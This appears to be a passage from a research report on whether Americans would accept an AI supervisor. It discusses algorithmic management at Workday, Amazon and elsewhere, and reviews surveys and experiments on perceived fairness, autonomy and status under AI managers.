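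To find out whether acceptance is changing, Quinnipiac would have to ask question 36 again in the same words, by telephone, and preferably after similar questions. Even then, with a sample like September's, the share willing to work under an AI supervisor would have to reach about 19% before the increase exceeded its margin of error. A real rise of two points in a year would probably go undetected until a third or fourth poll.

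## How much supervising does AI already do at work?

Some coverage of the Quinnipiac poll suggested that companies were already starting to use AI as a boss. ARY News wrote that the use of AI as a supervisor was "gaining traction". It cited Workday, whose agents can handle expense reports, and Amazon, where it claimed new AI workflows had taken over some middle managers' duties, "resulting in layoffs of thousands of managers". TechRadar also discussed the poll alongside companies' efforts to remove layers of middle management.

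Neither example matches the AI supervisor in Quinnipiac's question. Workday's expense agents don't assign tasks or set schedules, and Amazon has mostly given other reasons for its cuts. But software that assigns tasks or sets schedules is already common, and many people who would refuse an AI supervisor probably work with it.

### The parts of a supervisor's job

Software has got much further with some parts of supervising than with others.

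| Function | What software does today | Who usually has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Allocates activities and clients, gives instructions | A manager in most offices; often the software in warehouses and delivery |
| Scheduling | Forecasts demand, drafts rotas, finds replacements | A manager, though some products approve shift swaps |
| Monitoring | Records hours, speed, location and sometimes conversations | The software collects the data; a manager decides how to respond |
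| Evaluating | Sets targets, ranks staff, helps with performance reviews | A manager |
| Setting pay | Helps to reward good work, sometimes changes pay automatically | A manager, with exceptions |
| Approving requests | Checks expense claims and shift swaps against policy | The software for some routine requests; a manager for the rest |
| Disciplining | Helps to penalise poor work, sometimes suspends or dismisses people | A manager, with exceptions |
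| Coaching | Drafts development plans | A manager |

Managers keep the final say in most rows because most current applications assist them rather than fully automate their decisions, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. But algorithmic management can include automated decisions to suspend people, dismiss them or cut their pay, according to The Progressive Post, a magazine from a centre-left European think tank.

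Employers seem more cautious about using software for decisions that could hurt someone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed managers in six of them and found that 23% had software for rewarding good performance and 14% had software for sanctioning poor performance. Coaching has probably changed least. Workday (2024) announced an agent that writes personalised development plans, but someone still has to discuss the plan with the employee. About a third of the managers in the OECD survey said these tools had increased the need for social skills, such as empathy and resolving conflicts.

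A human supervisor also combines scheduling, monitoring and reviews. The person who makes the schedule may know that an employee was late on Tuesday because their child was ill, and can allow for that in the employee's next review. An employer could buy a separate program for each task without creating an AI supervisor, because none of the programs would be the boss.

### What Workday's agents do with an expense claim

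Workday's *Meet Travel & Expense Agent* (2026) and a May press release from Workday (2026) describe how an agent handles a business trip. An older administrator guide, Workday's *Concept* (2023), covers what happens once the employee has submitted the claim. Together they give roughly this process:

1. The employee tells the agent where and when they are going, and it proposes a trip that complies with company policy.
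2. Once the trip has approval, the agent books the flights and hotel and creates the expenses.
3. The agent matches receipts to the trip, looks for duplicates and breaches of policy, and drafts the expense report.
4. The employee checks the report and submits it.
5. The software sends the report to a manager, who can approve it, deny it or send it back for correction.
6. A specialist in the finance department pays the approved claim.

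The agent saves the employee a lot of typing. In an example from Workday's 2024 announcement, a traveller pays for breakfast at a café and gets a text requesting the receipt. The system matches the receipt to the card transaction and fills in that line of the expense report. In March, Workday (2026) gave the example of an employee who tells an agent to search their inbox for receipts every month, check them against policy and "send me a report to approve before submitting".

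Workday's guide predates its agents, so some employers may have automated the manager's step since then. In 2024 Workday promised that creating, submitting and approving expense reports would become "near-touchless". By May 2026, though, it was stressing that its agents follow customers' existing controls, and only early adopters had its AI travel agent. Workday's figure of more than 5 million expense reports a month covers all the reports its software processes, not just those handled by agents. Oracle's *Expenses Agent* describes a rival product that submits claims on a schedule and escalates only some of them to people, but it is still partly intended for human approvers and auditors.

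Even if an employer let an agent approve expense claims with no human involved, the agent wouldn't be anyone's boss. Approving a claim means checking a purchase against a rule, and the decision doesn't normally change the employee's tasks, shifts or prospects of promotion. Clerks in finance departments have long rejected claims from people they don't supervise. For most of the process, the employee tells the agent what to do and corrects its draft. An agent that decided whether a trip was worth making would be closer to a supervisor, because it would be deciding what work someone did.

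People can therefore welcome expense agents and reject AI supervisors without contradicting themselves. Respondents to Workday's own survey made much the same distinction, as they were much more comfortable with agents as teammates than as managers.

### What Workday's agents do with a schedule

Scheduling is a better example of AI doing a supervisor's work. Workday's *Meet Workforce Management Agent* (2026), a one-page brochure, shows how an agent would help Rosa, an imaginary store manager. A denim campaign has brought in more customers than expected, so the agent raises its forecast of hourly sales to 30% above plan and predicts a peak from Thursday to Saturday. It finds the store will be short-staffed and proposes five new shifts and two longer ones. Rosa can look at the details or click "Approve and Publish".

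Rosa has the final say, but the agent has identified the problem, worked out a solution and chosen the figures she sees first. The summary next to the button lists a benefit of about $18,400 and an added cost of $2,600. The full breakdown adds a $1,050 "predictive scheduling penalty", the kind of payment that some American cities require when an employer changes shifts at short notice. It then subtracts the total cost of $3,650 from the expected sales to get a "net revenue gain" of $14,750, without deducting what the store paid for the jeans. A manager in a hurry could easily approve the plan without noticing the penalty or realising that the gain isn't profit.

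The cashiers whose Saturday shifts get longer may not notice whether Rosa thought about the change for an hour or a second. They can still complain to a human manager, who can change the rota.

Other scheduling products require even less work from the manager. Workday's *2026R1*, a guide to its first software release of the year, describes an agent for finding replacement workers for shifts and a feature that plans meals and breaks automatically. Phenom's *Shift Scheduling in Frontline Worker Talent Management* demonstrates an app that checks a worker's request to swap shifts against availability and policy, and then approves it. If someone drops out at the last minute, a voice agent finds a certified replacement, checks the overtime rules and notifies the manager.

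Phenom sells this software, and its demonstration doesn't show how many employers let the program decide. Approving a swap that a worker requested is also a milder use of authority than ordering someone to work on Saturday. Still, it is a scheduling decision, which makes it more relevant to Quinnipiac's question than expense reports are.

Bramwell (2025) reported in *Workday Rolls Out Group of New AI Agents, Debuts ‘Flex Credits’* that Workday's new agents would take on performance reviews and workforce planning. An agent that collects examples of someone's work for a review is assisting the manager, but if the manager routinely signs whatever rating it suggests, the agent is closer to being the evaluator.

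### Amazon's warehouses, offices and management cuts

The software that directs Amazon's warehouse and delivery work is much like an AI supervisor. People often confuse it with the AI in Amazon's offices and the company's cuts to management, neither of which is much like one.

In warehouse and delivery work, software can assign people the next item to fetch or address to visit, and record how long they take. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), an American think tank, describes Amazon's automated monitoring and management of warehouse workers as an especially high-profile example of the risks of such systems. It links continuous productivity monitoring, combined with performance targets, to more mental distress and injuries. Such software is much older than today's AI agents, and Amazon's warehouses also have human managers.

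The evidence on AI in Amazon's offices is vaguer. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, on the "1,000-plus AI applications we're building across Amazon". He was talking about improving customers' experiences, and the number doesn't show how many of the applications, if any, do a manager's work.

The management cuts began with a September 2024 memo in which Jassy asked each large division to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who don't manage anyone) to managers by at least 15%. A division with ten individual contributors per manager would need to reach 11.5. If the number of individual contributors stayed the same, it would need 13% fewer managers:

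1 − 1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.13

The division could also reach the target without dismissing anyone, for example by moving managers into other jobs. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Jassy later said Amazon had beaten the target. Amazon then announced larger cuts to its corporate workforce in October 2025 and extended them in January (Amazon, 2026). Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) covers the most recent round.

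| Date | Change | Amazon's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | At least 15% more individual contributors per manager by the end of March 2025 | Too many layers and meetings; faster decisions; more "ownership" |
| October 2025 | About 14,000 fewer corporate roles | Less bureaucracy, fewer layers, more resources for the "biggest bets" |
| January 2026 | About 16,000 fewer roles | Fewer layers, more ownership, less bureaucracy |
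| December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 roles cut in books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources | A structure better suited to its priorities |

Amazon also cut about 250 jobs in devices and services in late October 2026. The December cuts came during its annual cloud-computing conference. Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* that the company had confirmed them.

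None of these figures is a count of managers. NBC Boston reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Jassy's 2024 plan could eliminate as many as 14,000 manager positions, which is easy to confuse with the 14,000 corporate roles Amazon cut a year later. According to AfroTech, the October 2025 cuts largely affected middle management, so ARY News was probably right that thousands of managers lost their jobs. Its claim that AI workflows caused the losses is weaker.

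Jassy said on an earnings call at the time that the October 2025 cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and attributed them to culture, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). In his 2024 memo, he complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and mentioned generative AI only as an area of investment. The January 2026 message didn't give AI as a reason either.

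Other statements from Amazon make a role for AI more plausible. Jassy had told employees in June 2025 that the company would need fewer people in some existing jobs as generative AI advanced, Retail Dive reported. The October message called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said Amazon needed fewer layers to move quickly enough. That argument is about competition, though, and doesn't imply that software had taken over the managers' duties. Amazon's denials aren't conclusive, because a company may prefer not to tell its staff that it is replacing them with AI.

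Even if AI made some of the cuts possible, it isn't necessarily supervising the people who remain. When a company removes a layer of management, the remaining managers can take on more people, employees can make more decisions themselves, and some meetings can stop. AI may also reduce the need for coordination. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review evidence that software developers who adopt AI spend less time on project management and more on technical work. The review also finds that traditional companies often change little.

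### How common is algorithmic management?

In an OECD survey published in 2025, 90% of American managers said their firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and Japan's figure was 40%. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in the six countries.

The survey counted fifteen uses of software:

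- **Instruction:** allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients and giving task instructions.
- **Monitoring:** tracking completed work, working time, speed, conversations, location, fatigue, and health and safety.
- **Evaluation:** setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work and keeping a leaderboard.

A firm needed only one of these to count as a user, and the software didn't have to involve AI. The OECD included tools that collect data about workers without processing it, so a digital time clock could qualify. The 90% is therefore a very poor measure of how many American firms have anything like an AI supervisor, though it is a good measure of how many use some software in management.

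American firms seem to use many of these tools. In the same survey, 76% of US managers said their firms provided at least ten of the fifteen tools, whereas European firms most often provided between three and five, according to the OECD. The difference is especially large for monitoring workers' conversations and communications. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 55% of US firms did this, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

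Estimates of algorithmic management depend heavily on how it is defined. According to EPRS, the 2024 European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks found that only 14.5% of firms used it. The OECD's figure for four large European countries was 79%. Surveys of workers fall in between. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, algorithmic management affected 42.3% of workers in the EU, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark.

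The most useful figure to compare with Quinnipiac's poll comes from a survey of American workers, in which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that automated management of tasks and schedules affected around a third of working adults. This measure is much narrower than the OECD's and covers the two functions Quinnipiac named. It also counts workers rather than firms, which matters because a whole firm counts as a user even if only one department uses one tool.

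In March 2026, 81% of blue-collar workers and 88% of white-collar workers were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor, so the share among all employed Americans was probably at least 80%. If a third of workers also had software managing their tasks or schedules, then at least 13% of workers had such software and were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor. This estimate is rough because the surveys are two years apart and the software may not be AI. But it suggests that many people who reject an AI supervisor already accept, or at least put up with, software that does part of a supervisor's job.

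In the OECD survey, 60% of managers whose firms used that software thought it improved their decisions, but 27% said they had difficulty following its logic and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Managers who can't follow the logic behind a recommendation may formally make the decision but in practice defer to the software.

### AI on the organisation chart

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Of these managers, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

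The 23% is a share of these managers, not of American companies. The researchers recruited them through a professional expert network, and about half were directors or vice presidents. Large firms and firms in technology and finance were more likely to have agents on their charts.

An agent can also have a place on the chart without being a boss. Wiles and colleagues give the example of "Heath Ledger", an imaginary agent in a finance department with a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, recommends whether to pay them and can schedule routine ones for payment, but a human manager must sign off before any money is paid out. The agent can give people small tasks by asking staff for missing documents, but it is plainly a closely supervised subordinate.

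The same researchers tested how well human sign-off works. They gave managers five documents containing deliberate errors and said the author was an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference. But among managers whose organisations already had agents on their org charts, those who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had. They also took less personal responsibility for the work and were more likely to ask for someone else to review it.

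This result comes from less than a quarter of the sample, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, a company that calls its agents "employees" may weaken human oversight even if it gives the agents no more formal authority.

### From tool to supervisor

AI agents that openly act as the boss seem to be rare and experimental. The clearest case from 2026 is the AI store manager that Daily Tech Insider covered. It helped fire someone, which goes well beyond drafting a work schedule, though a human presumably shared in that decision. This was a single experiment, so it doesn't show what ordinary employers do.

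The examples can be put in a rough order, according to how much authority the software has over workers.

| Place on the scale | Example | Relationship to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Workday's expense agent | Workers give it tasks and check the results |
| Junior colleague | The invoice agent described by Wiles and colleagues | It answers to a manager but can ask staff for documents |
| Manager's assistant | Workday's scheduling agent | It proposes shifts, and a manager approves them |
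| Manager's deputy | Phenom's shift-swap app | It decides routine requests within set rules |
| Dispatcher | Software that directs warehouse or delivery work | It assigns tasks and tracks performance all day, alongside human managers |
| Near-supervisor | The experimental AI store manager | It manages a store and has a part in dismissal |
| Supervisor | The program in Quinnipiac's question | It assigns tasks, sets the schedule and is the worker's direct boss |

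Amazon's management cuts don't belong on this scale because they changed how many human managers the company employed. The order of the rest is partly a matter of judgement. Someone who cares mainly about their hours might put the scheduling agent above the warehouse software. An employer could also move either one up or down by changing who has to approve its decisions.

A fairly simple program that tells a warehouse worker what to do every minute has more power over them than an advanced agent that can plan a trip, book it and file the expenses. Most of the new office agents are in the lower half of the authority scale, while the much older warehouse software is near the top.

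## Why do people refuse or accept an AI supervisor?

Quinnipiac didn't ask people why they would or wouldn't work under an AI supervisor, so this section relies on other research. Researchers have asked for reasons directly in a few surveys, but most of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which people read about an imagined situation and say how they, or someone in it, would react.

*Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) describes three weaknesses of vignette studies. People are poor at predicting their own feelings, they may rely on news coverage of AI managers, which is mostly negative, and they may answer an easier question, such as how they feel now about changing bosses. These are serious problems for predicting how people would behave under an AI supervisor. They matter less for explaining Quinnipiac's result, because question 36 was itself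 a very short vignette and its respondents were probably misled in the same ways.

### Feelings and circumstances

One common objection is that AI can't understand people's feelings or allow for their circumstances. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, describes a September 2016 online experiment with 228 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about one decision that either a manager or an algorithm had made about a worker, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

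| Decision | Manager | Algorithm | Gap | Approximate margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a factory maintenance task | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Calling in a café worker for a shift | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

(The margins are calculated from Lee's standard errors.)

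Participants thought the algorithm was much less fair than the manager at evaluating a worker, and they trusted it much less (2.5 against 5.0). They explained that an algorithm couldn't judge tone of voice, lacked intuition, and would mark someone down for a couple of "off days". Some had similar doubts about the café's scheduling. One said the algorithm wouldn't know how far the worker had to travel or what plans they had already made.

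Participants assumed the algorithm ignored these things, though nobody had told them it did. This assumption still seems common. In Resume Now's 2025 survey, more than half of workers said only humans could understand emotions, according to HR Dive.

### Reducing people to numbers

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, tested a related objection, that an algorithm leaves out whatever it can't count. In their first experiment, 199 people read that either an algorithm or the division managers had chosen which half of a company's workforce to promote or lay off. On a seven-point scale, they rated the algorithm's decisions 4.2 for fairness and the managers' 4.9.

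Participants thought the two gave about equal weight to measurable things such as hours worked and client billing. But they thought the algorithm gave less weight to leadership skills, attitude and potential (4.5 against 5.4). They also guessed that the algorithm considered more factors, about 7.5 compared with 6. So they thought the algorithm had the wrong kind of information rather than too little.

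The second experiment was larger and more realistic, and its effect was much smaller. The researchers told 1,654 employees of a private university about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Employees rated its fairness 3.35 on average when an algorithm would make the decisions and 3.52 when a human resources team would. What the process measured seemed to matter slightly more. It scored 3.58 when it stressed leadership, attitudes and potential, and 3.30 when it stressed profitability, hours and completed projects. All four averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so employees didn't much like any version. The gap of 0.17 points between an algorithm and a human team is far too small to explain by itself why 80% of people would refuse an AI supervisor.

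People also object to algorithms they actually work under. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online crowdworkers in three waves for *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*. They argue that a loss of context is a key, neglected influence on whether workers comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it.

### Being watched by an algorithm

People also feel less free when an algorithm is watching them. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In the first, 107 Americans recalled a time when a person had monitored and evaluated them and a time when AI had. They rated their autonomy at 3.3 out of 7 under the person and 2.8 under the AI.

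In the next two experiments, participants at an American university invented theme-park attractions over Zoom while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was just a Zoom account that the researchers had created. Both groups received a message that they weren't producing enough ideas. In the first experiment, 31% of those under the AI criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared with 7% of those under the assistant. The AI group also came up with fewer ideas when they later worked alone, an average of 6.1 compared with 8.4.

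That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the assistant had delivered the message in person. When the researchers delivered it in writing to both groups, the differences shrank but didn't disappear. Twelve percent criticised the AI and nobody criticised the assistant, and the AI's group averaged 6.2 ideas, compared with 7.7 for the assistant's group. Feeling less autonomous helped explain the criticism but not the drop in ideas.

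The fourth experiment asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analysed some of their calls. When the analysis was used to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human (2.5 against 2.9). When it was used to give them feedback to help them improve, they rated their expected autonomy at 3.2 under an algorithm and 3.0 under a human, a difference that could be due to chance. So people seem to mind being monitored by an algorithm more when the purpose is evaluation than when it is feedback. Quinnipiac's question didn't mention monitoring, but respondents could reasonably have assumed that a program assigning their tasks would also check whether they had done them.

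### Loss of status

People may also feel that working for a machine lowers their status. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024), 229 full-time workers rated the status their job gave them, then rated it again while imagining that an AI algorithm had replaced their boss. The average rating fell from 5.1 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

The researchers argue that people assume an algorithm can manage only simple work, so anyone who reports to one must have a simple job. In a later study, 802 people imagined that they or a colleague had taken a remote job in data management. They thought the job was less complex if an algorithm managed it than if a person did, and they rated its status lower (3.7 versus 4.1). They made the same assumption about a colleague's job as about their own, so wounded pride can't be the whole explanation. The status gap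 also persisted when people did a short task under what they believed was an algorithm or a person, although the same AI program gave the feedback in both cases.

White-collar workers in Quinnipiac's poll were somewhat more likely to refuse an AI supervisor. Fear of losing status might explain this, since they may have more status to lose, but the evidence for the difference is weak, and other explanations would fit it too.

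### Who answers for a bad decision?

A worker who gets an unfair schedule from a human manager can argue with the manager or go over their head, but with an AI supervisor, it may not be clear who is to blame or who could fix the problem. Dong and colleagues list a lack of accountability among the ethical concerns about AI management, but don't report how many people would refuse an AI supervisor because of it.

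The other evidence is indirect. Many of Lee's participants trusted the human manager because making such decisions was the manager's job, and one added that it was in the manager's own interest to choose well. An algorithm has no career at stake, so it lacks that incentive. Some managers in the OECD's survey were also unsure who was accountable for the software's mistakes, but the OECD didn't ask the workers affected. Accountability is a plausible reason for refusing an AI supervisor, but it has the least evidence of the five reasons.

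### The scheduling puzzle

Lee's results seem hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% of respondents were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor that assigned tasks and set schedules. Lee found no significant difference in fairness between algorithms and managers for those two kinds of decision.

Lee's detailed results resolve part of the conflict. The café called its worker in with only a few hours' notice, and many participants thought this was unfair whether a manager or an algorithm did it. They rated algorithmic scheduling as fair as a manager's, but both scored roughly in the middle of the scale. Each group also had only about 28 people, so Lee could easily have missed a moderate difference. Given the margin of error, people might consider algorithmic scheduling as much as 1.3 points less fair than a manager's.

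Task assignment is harder to explain away. Participants gave the algorithm 5.9 out of 7 for it, and the true gap is unlikely to be much more than 0.9 points. (Lee also cites a laboratory study with Baykal in which people thought an algorithm divided tasks less fairly than humans did.)

The word "supervisor" probably explains much of what remains. Lee's participants read about a single decision, and the algorithm wasn't anyone's boss. Quinnipiac asked about a "direct supervisor", and most people know that supervisors also evaluate and discipline staff. If respondents assumed the AI would do this too, they were partly judging it on evaluation, where Lee found a gap of 2.7 points. The contrast between teammates and managers in Workday's survey also suggests that the role matters.

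Losing human contact may also matter. Lee's participants could assume that the café still had a human manager, whereas the AI in Quinnipiac's question had taken the manager's place. A couple of participants thought the factory worker would be proud that a manager had trusted him with the task, and nobody seems to have expected him to feel that about an algorithm. Quinnipiac's wording both gave the AI the role and removed the human, so this explanation is hard to separate from the previous one.

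Opinion of AI may also have worsened since Lee's experiment, almost ten years before Quinnipiac's poll, though Gallup's figures don't show a steady decline. People's idea of AI has changed too. Lee told participants that an algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows, while many of Quinnipiac's respondents were presumably thinking of chatbots, which could have made them more or less willing to work under an AI supervisor.

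People can think an AI manager's decision is fair without wanting to work for one. Lee asked whether a decision was fair to "Chris" or "Riley", so participants could approve of an arrangement they would never have to live with. Each participant also saw only the manager or only the algorithm and didn't have to choose between them. Quinnipiac asked people whether they would take a job with an AI supervisor themselves, and many probably compared it with having a human boss.

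Answers also depend on how much people are committing to. In another of Jago and colleagues' studies, about 200 adults without full-time jobs expected lower status under an algorithm than under a person. Yet when they could view real job postings with one kind of manager or the other, 51% chose to see those with an algorithm. The study took place during the pandemic, and Jago and colleagues suggest that some participants were just curious. Viewing a posting doesn't commit anyone to the job, so the result doesn't mean that half would have accepted it. But it does suggest that people who expect to dislike an AI supervisor won't necessarily rule one out.

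The most likely explanation is the wording of the questions. Respondents probably took "supervisor" to mean much more than assigning tasks and setting schedules, and Quinnipiac asked about taking a job rather than about fairness. Worsening opinion of AI is probably a smaller factor.

### Why would anyone accept?

The main attraction of an AI supervisor is that it might not have favourites. When an algorithm assigned the factory task, many of Lee's participants thought the decision was fair because the algorithm had no bias and would treat everyone the same. Even for hiring, about half thought the algorithm's decision was at least somewhat fair, and a few said social skills or favouritism wouldn't sway it. Lee also cites an experiment by Shank in which people thought coercive behaviour was more just from a computer than from a human.

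How attractive an AI supervisor seems probably depends on the boss someone already has. *One in 10 Gen Zers want their boss to be replaced* (Royle, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 2,000 young Americans by EduBirdie, an essay-writing service. One in ten of the workers wanted an AI boss. Respondents said an AI would be nicer, fairer and more neutral than a human boss, and some thought it would be smarter. Others expected it to be easy to manipulate. Some said it would be "less scary" or that it "won't hit on me".

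EduBirdie benefits from press coverage, and Royle doesn't give the share who mentioned each reason, so the survey is better evidence that these reasons exist than of how common they are. Still, someone whose manager has harassed them would gain a lot from a supervisor that couldn't, even if it was mediocre at everything else. EduBirdie's head of human resources called the answers "a red flag for their managers", which seems right, because many of these young workers were complaining about human bosses as much as praising AI.

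Consistency is a weaker reason to accept an AI supervisor, because a consistent supervisor can treat everyone badly. Workers may even tolerate bad treatment more readily from an AI. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI manager could cut wages by 40% without making workers feel less fairly treated.

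### Biases against AI managers

Workers could be biased about an AI supervisor even if it had no biases itself. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) had 556 Americans solve a problem online in teams of three. They told each team that a manager, described as human or AI and as male, female or neither, would award £0.50 to the team's best player. They actually picked the winner at random.

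Before the task, participants rated every kind of manager at about 7 out of 10 for fairness. Afterwards, winners raised their ratings and losers generally lowered them. Ratings fell most for female AI managers, among both men and women.

The results are less clear than that sounds. One analysis adjusted for other factors and compared losers with people who had won under a male human manager.

| Manager who denied the award | Difference in women's ratings | Difference in men's ratings |
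|---|---|---|
| Female AI | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| AI of unspecified gender | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| Female human | −2.2 | −2.6 |

Women rated an AI of unspecified gender about as harshly as a female one, so they may have been reacting mainly to the fact that it was an AI. Men's ratings were more consistent with a bias against female managers. Some of these differences could also be due to chance.

A larger follow-up by the same research group didn't find the same bias. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) ran two experiments with 2,505 people, using a similar task. In the first, 1,157 participants read a short description of an AI manager, and the manager's gender made no significant difference to their ratings. In the second, participants saw a face instead, and rated feminine-looking AI managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking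 ones, especially when the participants had won the award.

People can apply gender stereotypes to AI managers, but the direction of the bias seems to depend on how the AI looks and what it decides. In the text experiment, winning the award affected ratings much more than anything about the manager did. An employer could probably avoid some of this bias by not giving its software a face or a gender.

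### Which objections could fade?

Some objections are about what AI currently does badly. In 2016, Lee's participants worried that hiring software would reject a good applicant for not using the right key phrases. That complaint is less convincing for current language models, which can read a whole personal statement. Lee expected such objections to change, and noted that people had once thought only humans could recognise speech. If AI supervisors became good at allowing for sick children and long commutes, fewer people would have reason to worry that they would ignore such circumstances.

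However, opinion could take a long time to catch up. When Newman and colleagues told university employees that the algorithm would consider leadership and attitudes, employees thought the process was fairer, but they still rated it less fair than a human team's review of the same things. Han and colleagues found some sign that reassurance works, since participants who had missed the award gave the AI manager slightly better ratings if they had read that it was highly competent.

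The loss of status could fade too, since it seems to depend on a belief that AI manages only simple work. In UVA Darden's *Robots at the Helm*, a co-author of the status study recommends "flipping perceptions" by emphasising that people in highly complex jobs also use AI tools. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call both status concerns and AI's lack of empathy "persistent challenges".

Employers could deal with some objections without improving the AI. They could use monitoring for coaching rather than evaluation, or name a person who is responsible for the AI's decisions. But these changes would make the AI less of a supervisor. If it never judges anyone's work, or if a human regularly overrules it, workers may reasonably feel that a human is still their boss.

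Other people object to being managed by a machine at all. Some of Lee's participants thought it was demeaning for a machine to evaluate a person, and one wrote that a job applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine". More accurate software wouldn't remove that objection. It might not satisfy someone who wants sympathy from their boss either, if they want the boss to care about them and not just respond correctly.

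None of these studies shows how many of the 80% objected to AI's faults and how many to machine authority, and many may have objected to both. Quinnipiac could find out by asking those who refused whether they would change their minds if the program were proven to manage people better than humans do. Its question about medical scans included a similar condition, and nearly everyone still wanted a human involved. Reading scans is very different from supervising workers, but the result suggests that better AI wouldn't be enough to win over most of the people who refused.

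## How do people behave when an AI does manage them?

Most Americans who would refuse an AI supervisor have presumably never had one. To see how people react when they do, Dong and colleagues randomly assigned people to work under an AI or a human for their 2024 paper. They also surveyed a separate group about AI managers, so they could compare people's stated views with their behavior.

In the survey, 66% of 488 people in the UK disapproved of replacing human managers with AI managers, about twice the share who disapproved of AI assistants (34.5%) or AI co-workers (29.6%). People who objected to AI managers tended to expect a loss of autonomy, a lack of respect and no way to appeal. Their objections were much less related to how competent they thought an AI would be.

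For the experiment, the researchers hired 504 workers on Mechanical Turk to take a personality test:

1. Each worker learned that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict.
2. The worker answered the test's 100 questions, which took about 15 minutes, and then some questions about motivation.
3. The next day, 363 workers came back and heard the verdict. The researchers had made about half of the verdicts wrong on purpose.
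4. The workers rated the fairness of the evaluation and said how willing they would be to do a similar task under each kind of manager.

Having an algorithm rather than a researcher as manager made no significant difference to the workers' performance, motivation, sense of fairness or commitment. Under the algorithm, 63.9% took the test seriously, compared with 64.3% under the researcher. Workers who took the test seriously but wrongly lost the bonus thought the evaluation was unfair, about equally under either manager.

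This looks like an attitude-behaviour gap, a difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do. But the survey and the experiment involved different people and different questions. The Britons gave an opinion on replacing managers in general, while the Mechanical Turk workers, most of them probably American, took one test. To measure the gap properly, researchers would need to ask people for their opinion and then give the same people an AI manager.

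### Why imagined reactions can mislead

The three weaknesses of vignette studies that Dong and colleagues describe (misjudged feelings, negative news coverage and the switch to an easier question) could make people expect to mind an AI manager more than they would. People usually underestimate how well they will adapt to a change and overestimate how much, and for how long, it will upset them. Imagining a boss may make this worse, because people who picture themselves in a low-status position feel less in control and expect more hostility. A worker might dread getting tasks from an AI, complain about it for two weeks and then hardly think about it, but a poll taken beforehand would record only the dread.

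News stories often describe the AI managers in Amazon's warehouses as exploitative and dehumanising. Those stories could be accurate and still be a poor guide to an AI that draws up shifts at a garden centre. It is easier to ask people how they feel now, but people tend to favour what they already have, so "unwilling" may partly mean that they would prefer things to stay as they are.

All three errors would push answers towards refusal. If the argument is right, Quinnipiac's 80% overstates how many people would mind an AI supervisor once they had one. The experiment didn't test the explanations separately, but two other studies that Dong and colleagues cite offer some support for the argument. In one, people expected job interviews with an AI to be less fair than interviews with a human. In the other, people who had just been through a simulated interview gave it about the same fairness rating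 whether the interviewer was an AI or a human.

Studies of workers who already have AI managers can't settle how people respond to being managed by AI. These studies often report more positive attitudes than vignette studies do, but workers who couldn't stand the AI may have left, and those who stayed may worry that their employer will read their answers.

### No significant difference isn't the same as no difference

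An experiment can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because it was too small to detect it. In the personality-test experiment, the gap in serious work was 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points:

1.96 × √(0.639 × 0.361 / 266 + 0.643 × 0.357 / 238) ≈ 0.084

So the algorithm could have lowered the share of people working seriously by almost 9 points or raised it by 8, and either effect would be large enough to matter to an employer.

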